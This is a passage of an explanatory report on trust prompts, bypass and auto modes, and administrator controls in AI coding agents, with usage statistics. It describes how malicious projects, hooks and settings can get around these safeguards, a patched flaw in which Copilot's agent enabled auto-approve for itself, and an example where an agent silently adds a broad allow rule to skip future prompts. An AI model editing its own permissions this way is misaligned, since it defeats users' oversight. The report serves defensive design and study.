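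Anthropic describes no equivalent of Restricted Mode for a user who declines to trust a folder. If the user declines when moving a running session to an unfamiliar folder, the session stays in the old one.

Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a Gemini CLI feature that was off by default as of August 2026. Once a user turns it on, Gemini CLI scans each new folder and lists the commands, hooks, MCP servers and settings it finds. It flags dangerous settings, such as those that approve certain tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. The user can then trust the folder, trust its parent, or refuse.

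If the user refuses to trust a project, Gemini CLI enters a safe mode in which it ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to any MCP servers. It also asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance everywhere, so auto-approve works only in projects the user has trusted. VS Code instead disables the agent when the user refuses trust.

Cursor, an AI code editor built from VS Code's code, supports Workspace Trust but ships with it off. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reported the firm Oasis Security's warning that, with this default, a project could run a command as soon as someone opened its folder. In *Agent Security*, Cursor explained that Workspace Trust's restricted mode breaks the AI features people use the editor for, and recommended opening untrusted repositories in a basic text editor.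 Both the default and the advice were unchanged in September 2026. The advice helps only people who are already suspicious of a repository, since Cursor shows no trust prompt by default.

Zed, another code editor, does the opposite and opens new projects in a restricted mode. According to Zed, the editor won't apply the project's settings or start MCP servers configured in them until the user grants trust.

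### Runs with nobody to ask

Claude Code never shows its trust prompt in a non-interactive run, where there may be nobody to answer it. In such a run, it ignores the project's allow rules unless the user has already trusted that exact folder, but the project's hooks can still run. Anthropic therefore tells users to decide what a repository may run on their machine before starting a non-interactive session in code they didn't write. Turning hooks off in personal settings is not enough, because the project's settings take precedence and can turn them on again.

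Claude Code is stricter with background sessions, as it is with the bypass warning. If someone starts one from a terminal in an untrusted folder, the trust dialog appears first. If no dialog can appear, Claude Code reports an error and doesn't start the session.

Older versions of Gemini CLI trusted the project folder automatically in unattended runs, according to Google's security advisory, reproduced in Mondoo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*. This was risky for automated jobs that review code from outside contributors, because a contributor could supply both the code and the settings under which the agent examined it. According to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*, version 0.41.0, from 5 May 2026, enforces workspace trust in unattended runs. With Trusted Folders on, Gemini CLI now stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless whoever set up the job has explicitly marked it as trusted. Google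 warned in the advisory that the change might break existing automated jobs.

### Which settings can request a mode

Claude Code ignores any request for bypass mode or auto mode in a project's settings files, so a project's author cannot use those files to turn on either mode for the user. Anthropic mentions no exception for trusted projects.

Suppose a developer clones a stranger's charting library that includes a settings file requesting bypass mode and instructions telling the agent to run a setup script first. The developer accepted the bypass warning months ago in another project, and that acceptance still applies. Claude Code ignores the project's request, so the session starts in Manual mode and the script triggers a permission prompt. If Claude Code obeyed the request, the session would start in bypass mode without a warning, and the script would run without a prompt. The developer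 would have agreed, at most, to trust the project, and the library's author would have made the choice that the bypass warning is supposed to leave to the user.

The table shows which sources can start a session in each mode. The last column follows Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, which calls bypass mode "YOLO mode".

| Source of the request | Claude Code, bypass mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Gemini CLI, YOLO mode |
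|---|---|---|---|
| An option given at launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's own settings file | Yes | Yes | No |
| The project's settings files | No | No | No |
| Settings deployed by an organization | Yes | Yes | No |

Google's rule is the strictest because even users can't make YOLO mode the default in a settings file. They have to turn it on at each launch, which takes more effort but keeps anyone from staying in the mode because of an old setting.

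Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on remote machines, are stricter than its local ones and ignore a bypass default in any settings file. Anthropic says this is to prevent a repository's settings from starting a cloud session in bypass mode. Claude Code shows no message when it ignores the setting, and the session starts in the mode selected in the menu.

These rules leave smaller gaps. Claude Code accepts other starting modes from a project's files, including acceptEdits, which lets the agent edit files in the working folder and run common file commands there, including deletion, without asking. A project's author can therefore remove some prompts, though not all. Gemini CLI has a similar mode for edits, which a settings file can select, and project settings override the user's own. With Trusted Folders off, it seems a project could select this mode without the user seeing a trust prompt.

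When a project requests auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request but then uses its built-in default instead of the user's own. The built-in default is now auto mode, so a user whose own default is Manual might end up in auto mode anyway. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting advice, however, such sessions start in Manual mode, so the result may depend on the version or the organization's configuration.

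A project's files can make Claude Code stricter. Any settings file can disable bypass mode or auto mode, and a project's deny rules apply even before the user has trusted the project. Accepting these restrictions makes sense because a malicious author gains little by adding them.

Claude Code keeps a user's personal rules for a project in a local settings file inside the project, and normally treats that file as the user's own. But if Git tracks the file, it may have come with the repository rather than from the user, so Claude Code doesn't apply the file's allow rules until the user trusts the folder.

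Other products keep trust lists or approval settings outside the project. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, stores its list of trusted folders in the user's home folder, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot CLI*, so a repository can't come with its own folder already marked as trusted. VS Code passes the user's own approval settings for terminal commands and web addresses to the program that runs Copilot's agent sessions. Microsoft says that VS Code does not copy the project's settings to that program.

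### When the agent edits its own configuration

The agent could also switch the mode on, because it usually has permission to edit the project folder, where many of the settings that control it are stored. In 2025, Microsoft patched a publicly disclosed flaw that let Copilot's agent turn on auto-approve for itself.

VS Code's August 2025 release made the agent ask before editing certain files. By default, these include files in common system folders, files outside the workspace, and dotfiles (files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold configuration). Microsoft explained that an accidental or malicious change to a configuration file could affect the user's machine immediately.

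Claude Code's list of protected paths is longer. Besides its own settings and the project's Git folder, it covers VS Code's project settings, dev container definitions, and the configuration files of several package managers. Many of these files can make another program run a command later, when Claude Code is no longer checking. For example, if the agent could freely edit VS Code's task file, it could add a command for the editor to run.

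The user can loosen this protection more than they realize. When the agent tries to edit the project's Claude Code settings, the prompt can offer to allow edits to the whole settings folder for the rest of the session. A user who accepts so that the agent can fix one line also allows it to change the other settings there.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a related flaw in Cursor that let a malicious project, or a file created by the agent, set up hooks without dedicated approval. Cursor 3.0.0 fixed the flaw.

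Because Claude Code allows edits to its protected paths in bypass mode, changes made in that mode can still have effects after it is turned off. Suppose a developer uses bypass mode for an hour to reorganize a project. To avoid the prompts that often stopped it in the past, the agent adds a broad allow rule to the local settings file. The next day the developer works in Manual mode and sees "manual mode on" in the status bar, but commands that match the new rule still run without a prompt, although the developer never approved the rule.

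One Claude Code setting blocks writes outside the working folders. While it is on, the agent's file-editing tools also can't change settings files in any mode, including bypass. Anthropic mentions only the editing tools, so a shell command might still change them. Claude Code can also be launched in a restricted session, where bypass mode is unavailable and the classifier can't approve changes to protected paths.

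A sandbox may not help either, because Docker's sandbox and Anthropic's dev container both share the project folder with the host by default. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that the agent can change Git hooks and VS Code's task files in that folder. If the developer has already trusted the folder, VS Code treats the agent's new task like any other. Docker recommends reviewing the agent's changes as carefully as a stranger's contribution.

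### Deciding before reading, and the cost of refusing

When a trust dialog appears, the user often knows little more than the project's name and origin. VS Code's dialog has users say whether they trust the project's authors because, as Dias explained, the editor can't determine whether code is malicious, but the user may know who wrote it. This works well for an employer's repository but less well for a popular open-source project, whose name the user may recognize without knowing who contributed last week's changes.

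Claude Code and Gemini CLI give the user more information by listing the settings the project would bring with it. A user can see that an unfamiliar project's settings would allow every Python command, and refuse. But the name of a hook may not reveal what its script does, and a prompt injection hidden in an ordinary text file wouldn't appear in the list because it isn't a setting.

Trust also carries over to later versions of the project, which may contain new hooks or settings. Gemini CLI asks only once per folder, and VS Code also remembers the user's answer. Anthropic says that Claude Code stores trust by repository or folder, but does not say whether it asks again when the project's settings change.

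VS Code's Restricted Mode lets people read a project's code before they trust it, and Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code* puts opening untrusted projects in this mode at the top of its checklist. But many people open an unfamiliar repository because they want an agent to explain it. VS Code disables the agent until they trust the folder, so they must either read the code themselves or trust it unread. If there are thousands of files, few people will read them all. Gemini CLI's safe mode makes it more practical to refuse trust, because the agent can still work if the user approves each action.

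In 2021, Microsoft found that Restricted Mode confused users in early versions of VS Code's Workspace Trust. VS Code opened folders in this mode, marked the restriction with small icons, and asked for trust only when a feature needed it. People ignored the notification and missed the icons. Dias reported that in user studies they thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. Microsoft then switched to a dialog that users had to answer when they opened a folder.

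That dialog brought the opposite problem. A developer writing as dillonhafer (2021) had more than 200 projects on his machine, most of them older than the feature, and complained that the prompt was training him to click yes repeatedly. He added that VS Code would then treat each click as a careful decision when he was only trying to open his files. This is one person's complaint, but repeated clicking is a likely result of asking the same question about hundreds of folders that are nearly all safe.

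Trusting a parent folder removes most of these repeated prompts, but in VS Code it also covers whatever the user adds later, including a stranger's repository cloned into the folder. Dias avoided this by keeping unfamiliar code in a separate, untrusted folder. Claude Code, by contrast, prompts again in an interactive session for a repository nested inside a trusted folder.

In 2026 Microsoft made Restricted Mode the starting point again, returning to something close to the design it had abandoned. The banner is easier to see than the old icons, and trying to open a terminal now brings up an explanation, so fewer people may think the editor is broken. Microsoft's documentation gives no figures to show whether this has happened.

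None of these vendors appears to have published the share of users who accept a project trust prompt. The closest evidence is Dias's remark, without a number, that usage data showed a "very low rate" of granting trust through the early notification. Many users hadn't noticed the question, so the low rate doesn't show that they were cautious. A high rate for the later dialog would also be hard to interpret, because most folders that developers open may be their own work or their employer's. To measure how well the prompt screens projects, a vendor would need to compare how often people accept it for their own projects and for strangers' repositories.

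## Administrator controls over unsupervised modes

A developer can accept a bypass warning or trust a project without anyone else's approval, even if the code and passwords at risk belong to their employer. Managed settings let the employer control these decisions.

### How a managed setting reaches a machine

A company can ban bypass mode in Claude Code through Anthropic's online admin console, and Claude Code downloads the ban when an employee signs in with a company account. The company can also push the ban through mobile device management (MDM), the software organizations use to configure staff computers, or save it as a file in a system folder on each machine.

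The ban holds because managed settings override user settings, project settings and options typed at launch, and because the operating system normally lets only an administrator change the system folder or the MDM profile. On Windows, Claude Code can read managed settings from one place that ordinary users can edit, but it ignores that place whenever an administrator's source is present. Claude Code keeps a local copy of settings from the console and checks for changes at startup and about once an hour. If someone edits the copy, the next successful download replaces it.

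Administrators can also cancel their own ban by accident. By default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source that contains any, and ignores most of what the other sources contain. If a security team bans bypass mode in a file on every machine, and another team later sets a default model in the console, Claude Code stops applying the file because the console ranks higher. It shows no warning, although a status command lists the skipped source. Anthropic lists some settings that Claude Code reads from every source, but the bypass switch isn't one of them. Administrators can prevent this by configuring Claude Code to merge all sources, so that the strictest value of each lock applies.

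Copilot uses a different order. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, MDM settings take precedence over settings from the server, and files come last. VS Code also has its own device policies, which administrators deploy through Windows Group Policy, macOS profiles or a system file on Linux. If a device policy and a Copilot managed setting cover the same control, the Copilot setting takes precedence.

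The products also differ in what happens when a policy is broken or missing. If Claude Code cannot read the value of its bypass switch, recent versions treat the ban as active, and if the whole file is malformed, Claude Code refuses to start. But if the operating system denies access to the file and no other source supplies a policy, sessions start without one. In VS Code on macOS, a syntax error in a policy prevents the setting from applying, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026, describes cloud delivery to Codex as "best-effort". If the download fails and Codex has no valid saved copy, it continues without those requirements, though some versions may instead refuse to load. Refusing is safer, but a network failure could then stop a whole company's developers from using the tool.

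### Forbidding a mode

Claude Code has one switch that disables bypass mode and another that disables auto mode. A company can therefore forbid bypass mode, which runs without any reviewer, and still allow auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts. Disabling only auto mode would make little sense as a safety measure, since bypass mode is riskier and would still be available.

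Administrators have been able to turn off auto mode since it launched as a research preview, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained how to do so. This control has mattered more since auto mode became the default in August 2026, because where it is the default, staff are in auto mode instead of Manual unless an administrator changes the setting. Anthropic kept the mode opt-in for Enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change.

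VS Code has separate controls for Allow all, Assisted permissions and global auto-approval. Disabling global auto-approval doesn't block Allow all, so an administrator who wants to block both has to disable each one. Microsoft calls global auto-approval "extremely dangerous" and never recommends it, even in a container, because developers' keys may be available there.

In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced the control over Allow all, a setting that stops both VS Code and Copilot CLI from skipping permission prompts. An administrator adds it to a file in one of the organization's private repositories, and Copilot applies it to everyone who has a Business or Enterprise license through the company's account, so the company doesn't have to configure each computer. The setting requires VS Code 1.122 or later, but administrators can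 make the AI features unavailable to developers on older versions until they update.

In Codex, administrators list the modes and approval policies they permit. To rule out full access, they list only the sandboxed modes and the policies under which Codex can still ask for approval. If a user requests anything else, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. A list of permitted modes should also exclude any mode OpenAI adds later, whereas a switch blocks only one specific mode. Administrators can also require model review, so that users can't choose to approve actions themselves.

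Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three modes. Auto-review, the recommended default, uses a classifier to review calls that are neither pre-approved nor sandboxed. Allowlist runs pre-approved actions, and Run Everything is the bypass mode. Administrators can choose which modes their users get, but apparently only on the Enterprise plan. In *How do I disable Agents for a Team*, William_MacDonald asked how to stop AI from running commands on his team's machines. A Cursor employee replied that each developer could require approval in their own settings, but that administrators needed Enterprise to enforce this centrally or disable Run Everything. William_MacDonald objected that small and medium-sized companies need such controls too. The exchange is undated, but Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* still describes most enforcement features as Enterprise-only.

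An administrator can also disable a Cursor mode unintentionally. The Auto-review classifier runs on small models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, and blocking that model may make Auto-review unavailable even if company policy allows it.

### Defaults, sandboxes and forced prompts

Administrators can also change how a mode works without forbidding it. The weakest option is a default that the user may change. In VS Code, an administrator can start everyone in Assisted permissions, and developers can still switch to any other permitted level. In Codex, managed defaults override options given at launch. Users can change the defaults during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts.

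A company can also require a sandbox. OpenAI does so in its own use of Codex, and a reviewing model approves low-risk actions that would otherwise interrupt the user. VS Code enforces a managed sandbox only in sessions that use the Copilot harness, the software that runs Copilot's agent and its tools. The older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove by February 2027, cannot enforce one.

Forced prompts keep a person involved in particular actions. For example, a company could let the agent edit and test code freely but require approval for every `git push`, which publishes the code. VS Code and Codex support such rules for commands. In Codex, an administrator's command rules can only require a prompt or forbid the command, so a mistaken rule can't approve a command. In Claude Code, a company can require a prompt each time the agent uses a tool from a connected service, such as a ticket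 system. Anthropic says that in sessions the setting reaches, this prompt appears even in bypass mode.

If an administrator enables Claude Code's sandbox and adds a rule requiring a prompt before every shell command, sandboxed commands still run without a prompt by default. A rule for a particular command, such as `git push`, still triggers a prompt.

Cursor's closest equivalent is less exact because a classifier has to interpret the team's written instructions, such as "every AWS CLI command should go through approval first", and Cursor warns that the classifier can make mistakes. In *Company wide*, Aidan_Do1 asked for a policy under which certain commands could never run automatically, and Cursor staff suggested hooks. When another user objected that developers could disable hooks on their own machines, staff replied that companies can distribute them centrally.

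| Power | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid a mode | Separate switches for bypass mode and auto mode | Separate controls for Allow all, Assisted permissions and global auto-approval | List of permitted approval policies and sandbox modes | Choice of available modes, on the Enterprise plan |
| Set a default users may change | Yes | Yes | Yes, restored at each launch | No separate control described |
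| Require a sandbox | For shell commands | In Copilot harness sessions | Yes | For terminal commands, but Run Everything doesn't use it |
| Force prompts | For chosen tools or commands | For chosen shell commands in Copilot harness sessions | For chosen commands | Instructions to the classifier, or hooks |

One VS Code policy marks individual tools as ineligible for automatic approval. According to Microsoft's administrator guide, these tools always ask for approval only in the Local harness, although according to its policy reference they always ask. In the Copilot harness, the policy removes Allow all for the whole session, but Assisted permissions can still approve the tool. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to test the policy by trying a harmless action it should block, in the harness their developers use.

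### What a blocked developer sees

When a policy blocks a permission level, VS Code keeps it in the menu but disables it, with the label "Disabled by policy", a briefcase icon and an explanation. It hides levels that the session doesn't support. Developers can therefore tell whether their company has blocked a level or the session doesn't support it.

Developers also learn from the label that a faster mode exists and that their employer has ruled it out. Some will ask for an exception, which could reveal that the policy is too strict for their work. Others may look for the same mode in another product. Hiding the mode would draw less attention to it, but people who had read about it would waste time looking for it.

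The label can give the company's reasons only if someone has written them down. When a policy blocks an agent such as Claude or Codex, Microsoft suggests that developers run a diagnostic command to identify the policy, then contact the IT team. This works only if someone on that team can judge the request.

### Moving the decision away from the user

A persistent user can get past the other hurdles by accepting the warning, switching to an ordinary account or trusting the folder. Under a managed ban, the developer has to persuade an administrator, so a reason for wanting the mode matters more than a willingness to click through warnings.

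There is a good case for letting an administrator decide whether developers can use bypass mode. If an agent leaks customer records, the company bears most of the loss, while the developer who chose that mode may have been trying to save an hour. An administrator can also learn from other teams' accidents that an individual developer never hears about.

An administrator usually knows less about the task than the developer does. One developer may be changing the live billing system while another is testing a throwaway program on a virtual machine with invented data. A company-wide ban on unsupervised modes protects the billing system, but it also slows the second developer for almost no benefit.

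GitHub lets administrators override some settings for particular teams. Codex can apply different rules to different groups, and a stricter sandbox rule to laptops than to dedicated development machines. However, it recognizes machines by name, and OpenAI warns against treating a name as proof of which machine it is. Teams and machines are also only rough guides to risk, since the same developer may do both high-risk and low-risk work on one computer.

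In a post on Cursor's forum, *Team Admin specified auto-run whitelist*, a user in an enterprise environment complained that, under a broad restriction, a routine programming task stalled many times while the agent waited for approval. The user asked Cursor to let administrators who disable automatic running still permit chosen commands and the deletion of files in the project folder. This is one user's experience, but it points to a weakness in banning bypass mode alone, since people then go back to answering permission prompts.

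### Where the controls stop

An employee's unmanaged personal laptop doesn't receive policies delivered to devices, and it can receive policies delivered through an account only if the employee signs in with the work account. On managed machines, vendors can partly close this gap by restricting which accounts employees use. VS Code can disable its AI features until the user signs in with an account from an approved organization, and Cursor's *Enterprise settings*, in a version from 2025, describes a policy that logs out users from unapproved teams.

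Developers with administrator rights on a machine can change its managed settings. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that MDM software can redeploy the policy on a schedule, so such changes need not last.

Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read the policy on the developer's computer, so the developer's company has to deliver it through the console. Cowork, another agent feature in the Claude desktop app, never downloads Claude Code's settings from the console. When Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, it has no device policy to read either, so neither way of delivering Claude Code's managed settings works.

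Managed settings also apply only to the product they were written for. VS Code disables the Claude and Codex agents whenever Copilot's managed settings are active, because those agents cannot enforce those settings. Since version 1.147, administrators can allow the agents anyway, but they then run without Copilot's managed permission and sandbox controls. A company that allows several agent tools must therefore maintain a policy for each.

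Users can get around much of a ban on unsupervised modes by saving broad allow rules. In Claude Code, users barred from bypass mode can still save rules that approve many commands, unless the administrator restricts Claude Code to the company's own rules. That restriction discards users' personal deny and ask rules too, so the company has to supply any it relies on. It can also stop Cowork from writing to folders the user has connected, because Cowork uses allow rules to grant that access. In VS Code, disabling global auto-approval makes the editor ignore saved tool approvals and offer only one-time approval.

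A correctly configured policy can also fail to reach users. In *Auto-Run in Sandbox config disappeared in clients*, a Cursor customer reported that the company's automatic-run settings had stopped reaching all its users one afternoon. The audit log showed no change by an administrator, and saving the same settings again fixed the problem.

### How many organizations use these controls

Anthropic, Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and Cursor do not appear to have published how many organizations forbid bypass mode, require a sandbox or force prompts. The available examples come mostly from vendors' announcements, and they concern companies that encouraged a mode rather than banned one.

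Anthropic says that the health company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. One administrator's choice can therefore apply to a whole company, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those employees use Claude Code or stayed in auto mode.

Anthropic also says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that the mode catches problems without slowing legitimate work. The figure doesn't establish either claim, because it doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones blocked by mistake.

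## How many users get past the hurdles

Users can get past most hurdles without anyone else's permission, and usage data give some idea of how often they do. Anthropic appears to be the only vendor that has published such data.

### Auto-approve and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. These are shares of sessions, not of users, so the 20% could mean that a fifth of newer users always use auto-approve or that all of them use it in a fifth of their sessions.

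Anthropic describes full auto-approve as letting Claude run "without any manual approval". That fits bypass mode best, though a session in which saved allow rules covered every command might fit too. The sample includes only interactive use, not scripts or automated jobs, by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The upper end of the curve describes very heavy users, because the study came out on 18 February and anyone in it with 750 sessions had reached that number in five months at most, which is nearly five sessions a day.

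Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign that users slowly come to trust the tool. It also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users who wanted auto-approve all along but took a while to set it up. In these data, a user who first hears of bypass mode in their hundredth session would look the same as one who needed a hundred sessions to trust the agent.

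The rise could also happen without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code, and 20 of them use full auto-approve in every session while the other 80 never do, so the rate among new users is 20%. If all 20 go on to 750 sessions but only 30 of the other 80 do, the rate at 750 sessions is 20 out of 50, or 40%. People who work with agents all day may have disliked prompts from the start. Auto-approve could also cause the high session counts, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval leaves its user free to start another session.

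There is some evidence that developers differ in this way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. But the survey asked each developer only once, so it doesn't show whether these differences existed from the developers' first sessions. Anthropic could find out by following the same users from their first session to their 750th.

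### What interruptions measure

Anthropic also measured how often users interrupt Claude during a turn, which runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a less favorable conclusion from the same numbers, that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

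The Decoder's point is reasonable, since the share of sessions in full auto-approve rose by about 20 percentage points while the share of interrupted turns rose by about 4. Anthropic also concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions are unrelated to safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous command, but Anthropic doesn't list danger as a separate reason.

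Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to the logging. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers, although the paper describes them as early adopters. In another 45.7% of turns, about ten times as many, they objected after the agent had finished, usually by correcting its work or reporting that something had failed.

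People who give up permission prompts and watch the agent instead can correct it after a mistake. This works well for bad code, which the developer can throw away, but it doesn't bring back a deleted database. Watching also leaves little time to react, since Anthropic puts the median turn at around 45 seconds.

### A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode

Anthropic reports that by August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The users in those sessions had passed every hurdle that Claude Code places before the mode. The figure excludes sessions that switched to bypass mode later.

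This is a share of sessions, and the share of users may be quite different. Suppose 10 of 100 users always work in bypass mode and run 30 sessions a week each, while the other 90 never use it and run 10 each. Bypass mode then accounts for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, even though only 10% of users work in it.

August's 25% and February's 20% and 40% can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The February study covered only people who had joined since September 2025, grouped them by experience, and counted full auto-approve. The August figure covers all interactive sessions and is based on the mode in which they started. User growth also makes any overall average harder to interpret. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and if newcomers use auto-approve less, their arrival can lower the overall share even while every individual uses it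 more.

Anthropic published the 25% figure a week before it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. Some people who had chosen bypass mode only to avoid the prompts may have switched to auto mode since then, so the current share could be lower.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users "have used bypassPermissions or clicked 'don't ask again' on Bash", where `bypassPermissions` is the setting for bypass mode and Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. The figure combines two very different choices. A developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` and has read every other prompt since counts towards the 62%, and so does one who has run everything in bypass mode for a year. The total could be 62% whether 60% of users had tried bypass mode or only 5% had.

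"Have used" also covers anyone who ever made either choice, including people who tried bypass mode for an afternoon and went back to Manual. The 62% is a fair sign that most users have at some point turned off at least one kind of shell prompt. It does not measure how many have used bypass mode, a number Anthropic has not published separately.

### Counts from outside Anthropic

OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub, Google and Cursor do not appear to have published the share of users or sessions in their unsupervised modes. Outside researchers have looked for clues in configuration files that developers put on GitHub, and two studies counted the allow rules in them. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 personal settings files for Claude Code and found that 14.5% let the agent run any Python script. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups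 and found comparably broad permissions in 2.5% of them.

Neither count shows how many people use bypass mode. Switching it on with a launch option leaves no record in the project's files. People in bypass mode also see almost no prompts, so they rarely get the chance to click "don't ask again", and their settings files may look stricter than those of cautious users in Manual mode. Developers normally keep their personal settings files out of public repositories, so those who publish them are an unusual sample. Kapner and colleagues distinguish the permissions written in a file from how the tool interprets them and from what happens when someone runs the agent, which they did not measure.

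In 41% of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. This figure doesn't show whether those developers used auto-approve, because a developer can approve every edit by hand and still let the agent write all of the code.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of respondents said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. The remaining 37% do not necessarily use bypass mode, since some may work in a sandbox or rely on a reviewing model. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Usage data would miss this, because a count by mode would include them among the users who approve actions manually. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample.

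Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports in which agents deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. Auto-approve contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. Comparing this share with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show whether that mode is more dangerous than the others. The reports cover 13 products over two years, 83 of them describe weaknesses without any demonstrated harm, and nobody knows how many accidents go unreported in each mode. Developers who switched off every check may be less willing to report an accident publicly.

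### When a hurdle is worth the trouble

A rough calculation helps to show why so many people get past the hurdles. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a user sees 30 permission prompts in a session and spends 5 seconds on each. Auto-approve then saves 150 seconds per session. Over many sessions, the user's net gain in time is:

sessions × (prompts × seconds per prompt − repeated cost) − one-time cost

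A user makes up the time spent on a one-time 60-second hurdle after 12 prompts, within the first session. If the hurdle came back at every launch, it would take up 40% of the time saved. Over 200 sessions, the total saving is 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes, so a user who cared only about time should turn back from a one-time hurdle only if it took longer than that.

| Hurdle | Total cost over 200 sessions | Share of the saving it uses up |
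|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, once | 1 minute | 0.2% |
| 30 minutes, once (such as setting up a container) | 30 minutes | 6% |
| 60 seconds, every session | 3 hours 20 minutes | 40% |
| 150 seconds, every session | 8 hours 20 minutes | 100% |

Users see an acknowledgement dialog only once and can accept it in a few seconds, so if it deters anyone, it must be because of what they read in it.

The result depends on how long people spend on each prompt, and the most careful readers have the most time to gain from turning the prompts off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, 47.7% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skimmed them. In a session with 30 prompts, auto-approve would save 450 seconds for someone who spends 15 seconds on each, but only 30 seconds for someone who clicks yes after one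 second. For that second person, a 60-second hurdle at every launch would take longer than the time saved.

The number of prompts varies too. Zhong and colleagues describe users who face hundreds in a session, which would multiply the time saved. Prompts can also delay work for far longer than it takes to answer them. If the agent stops at a prompt two minutes after the user goes for coffee and then sits idle for ten minutes, the delay is four times the 150 seconds in the example.

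A small hurdle before the riskiest mode should deter more people when a safer mode with few prompts is freely available. The calculation compares auto-approve with answering every prompt, but most new Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode, which already removes most prompts. If a user still sees two prompts per session in auto mode, bypass mode saves only another 10 seconds per session. The user then needs six sessions to recover the time spent on the one-time hurdle, and never recovers the time spent on the repeated one.

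### Perceived risk and immediate effort

The calculation so far assumes that auto-approve adds no risk. The 8 hours and 20 minutes saved over 200 sessions amount to about one working day. A user who expects bypass mode to cause one extra lost day of work in every 1,000 sessions still saves much more time than they lose, while one who expects an extra lost day in every 100 sessions is better off keeping the prompts. Only the extra losses count, because accidents also happen in Manual mode. A warning that took three seconds to read would change the decision if it moved a user from the first estimate to the second.

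In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 68% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that an agent might leak secrets, and 62% that it might run unsafe commands. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about limiting an agent's reach, making its actions visible, or being able to undo its changes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Such developers may stay in Manual mode for reasons unrelated to the hurdles, in which case removing every dialog would not change their choice.

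People also tend to weigh present effort more heavily than the same effort later, which economists call present bias. This can make a hurdle matter far more than the time it takes would suggest. Putting off the 30-minute container setup until the next session adds only 150 seconds of prompts. If half an hour of work today feels even 10% worse than half an hour tomorrow, it feels like 33 minutes, which is more than the 32 and a half minutes the user would spend by waiting. The same reasoning applies tomorrow, so the user may put the setup off 200 times and spend a whole working day answering prompts to avoid half an hour of setup.

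A one-minute hurdle is too small for that trap unless users weigh the present very heavily. It can still stop users who consider only the current session. A user who gets tired of prompts halfway through a session, and did not enable bypass mode at launch, has to restart. Suppose restarting takes 60 seconds and the five remaining prompts would take 25 seconds to answer. Restarting would then lose time in this session, and if the user forgets to enable bypass mode at the next launch, the same will probably be true halfway through that session.

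Present bias also gives users a reason to avoid permission prompts, because each prompt is a small annoyance now, while the accident it might prevent is in the future and may never happen. Which effect is stronger probably depends on when the user meets the hurdle. At the start of a first session, the user hasn't seen any prompts yet, and the warning may seem like a good reason to decline. After forty prompts in an afternoon, the user may see the same warning as just an obstacle to stopping them.

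### The missing comparison

None of these figures measures how many people the hurdles stopped. A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode with the hurdles in place, but without them the share might have been 26% or 60%. Finding out would require comparing the same tool with and without a hurdle, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an agent tool.

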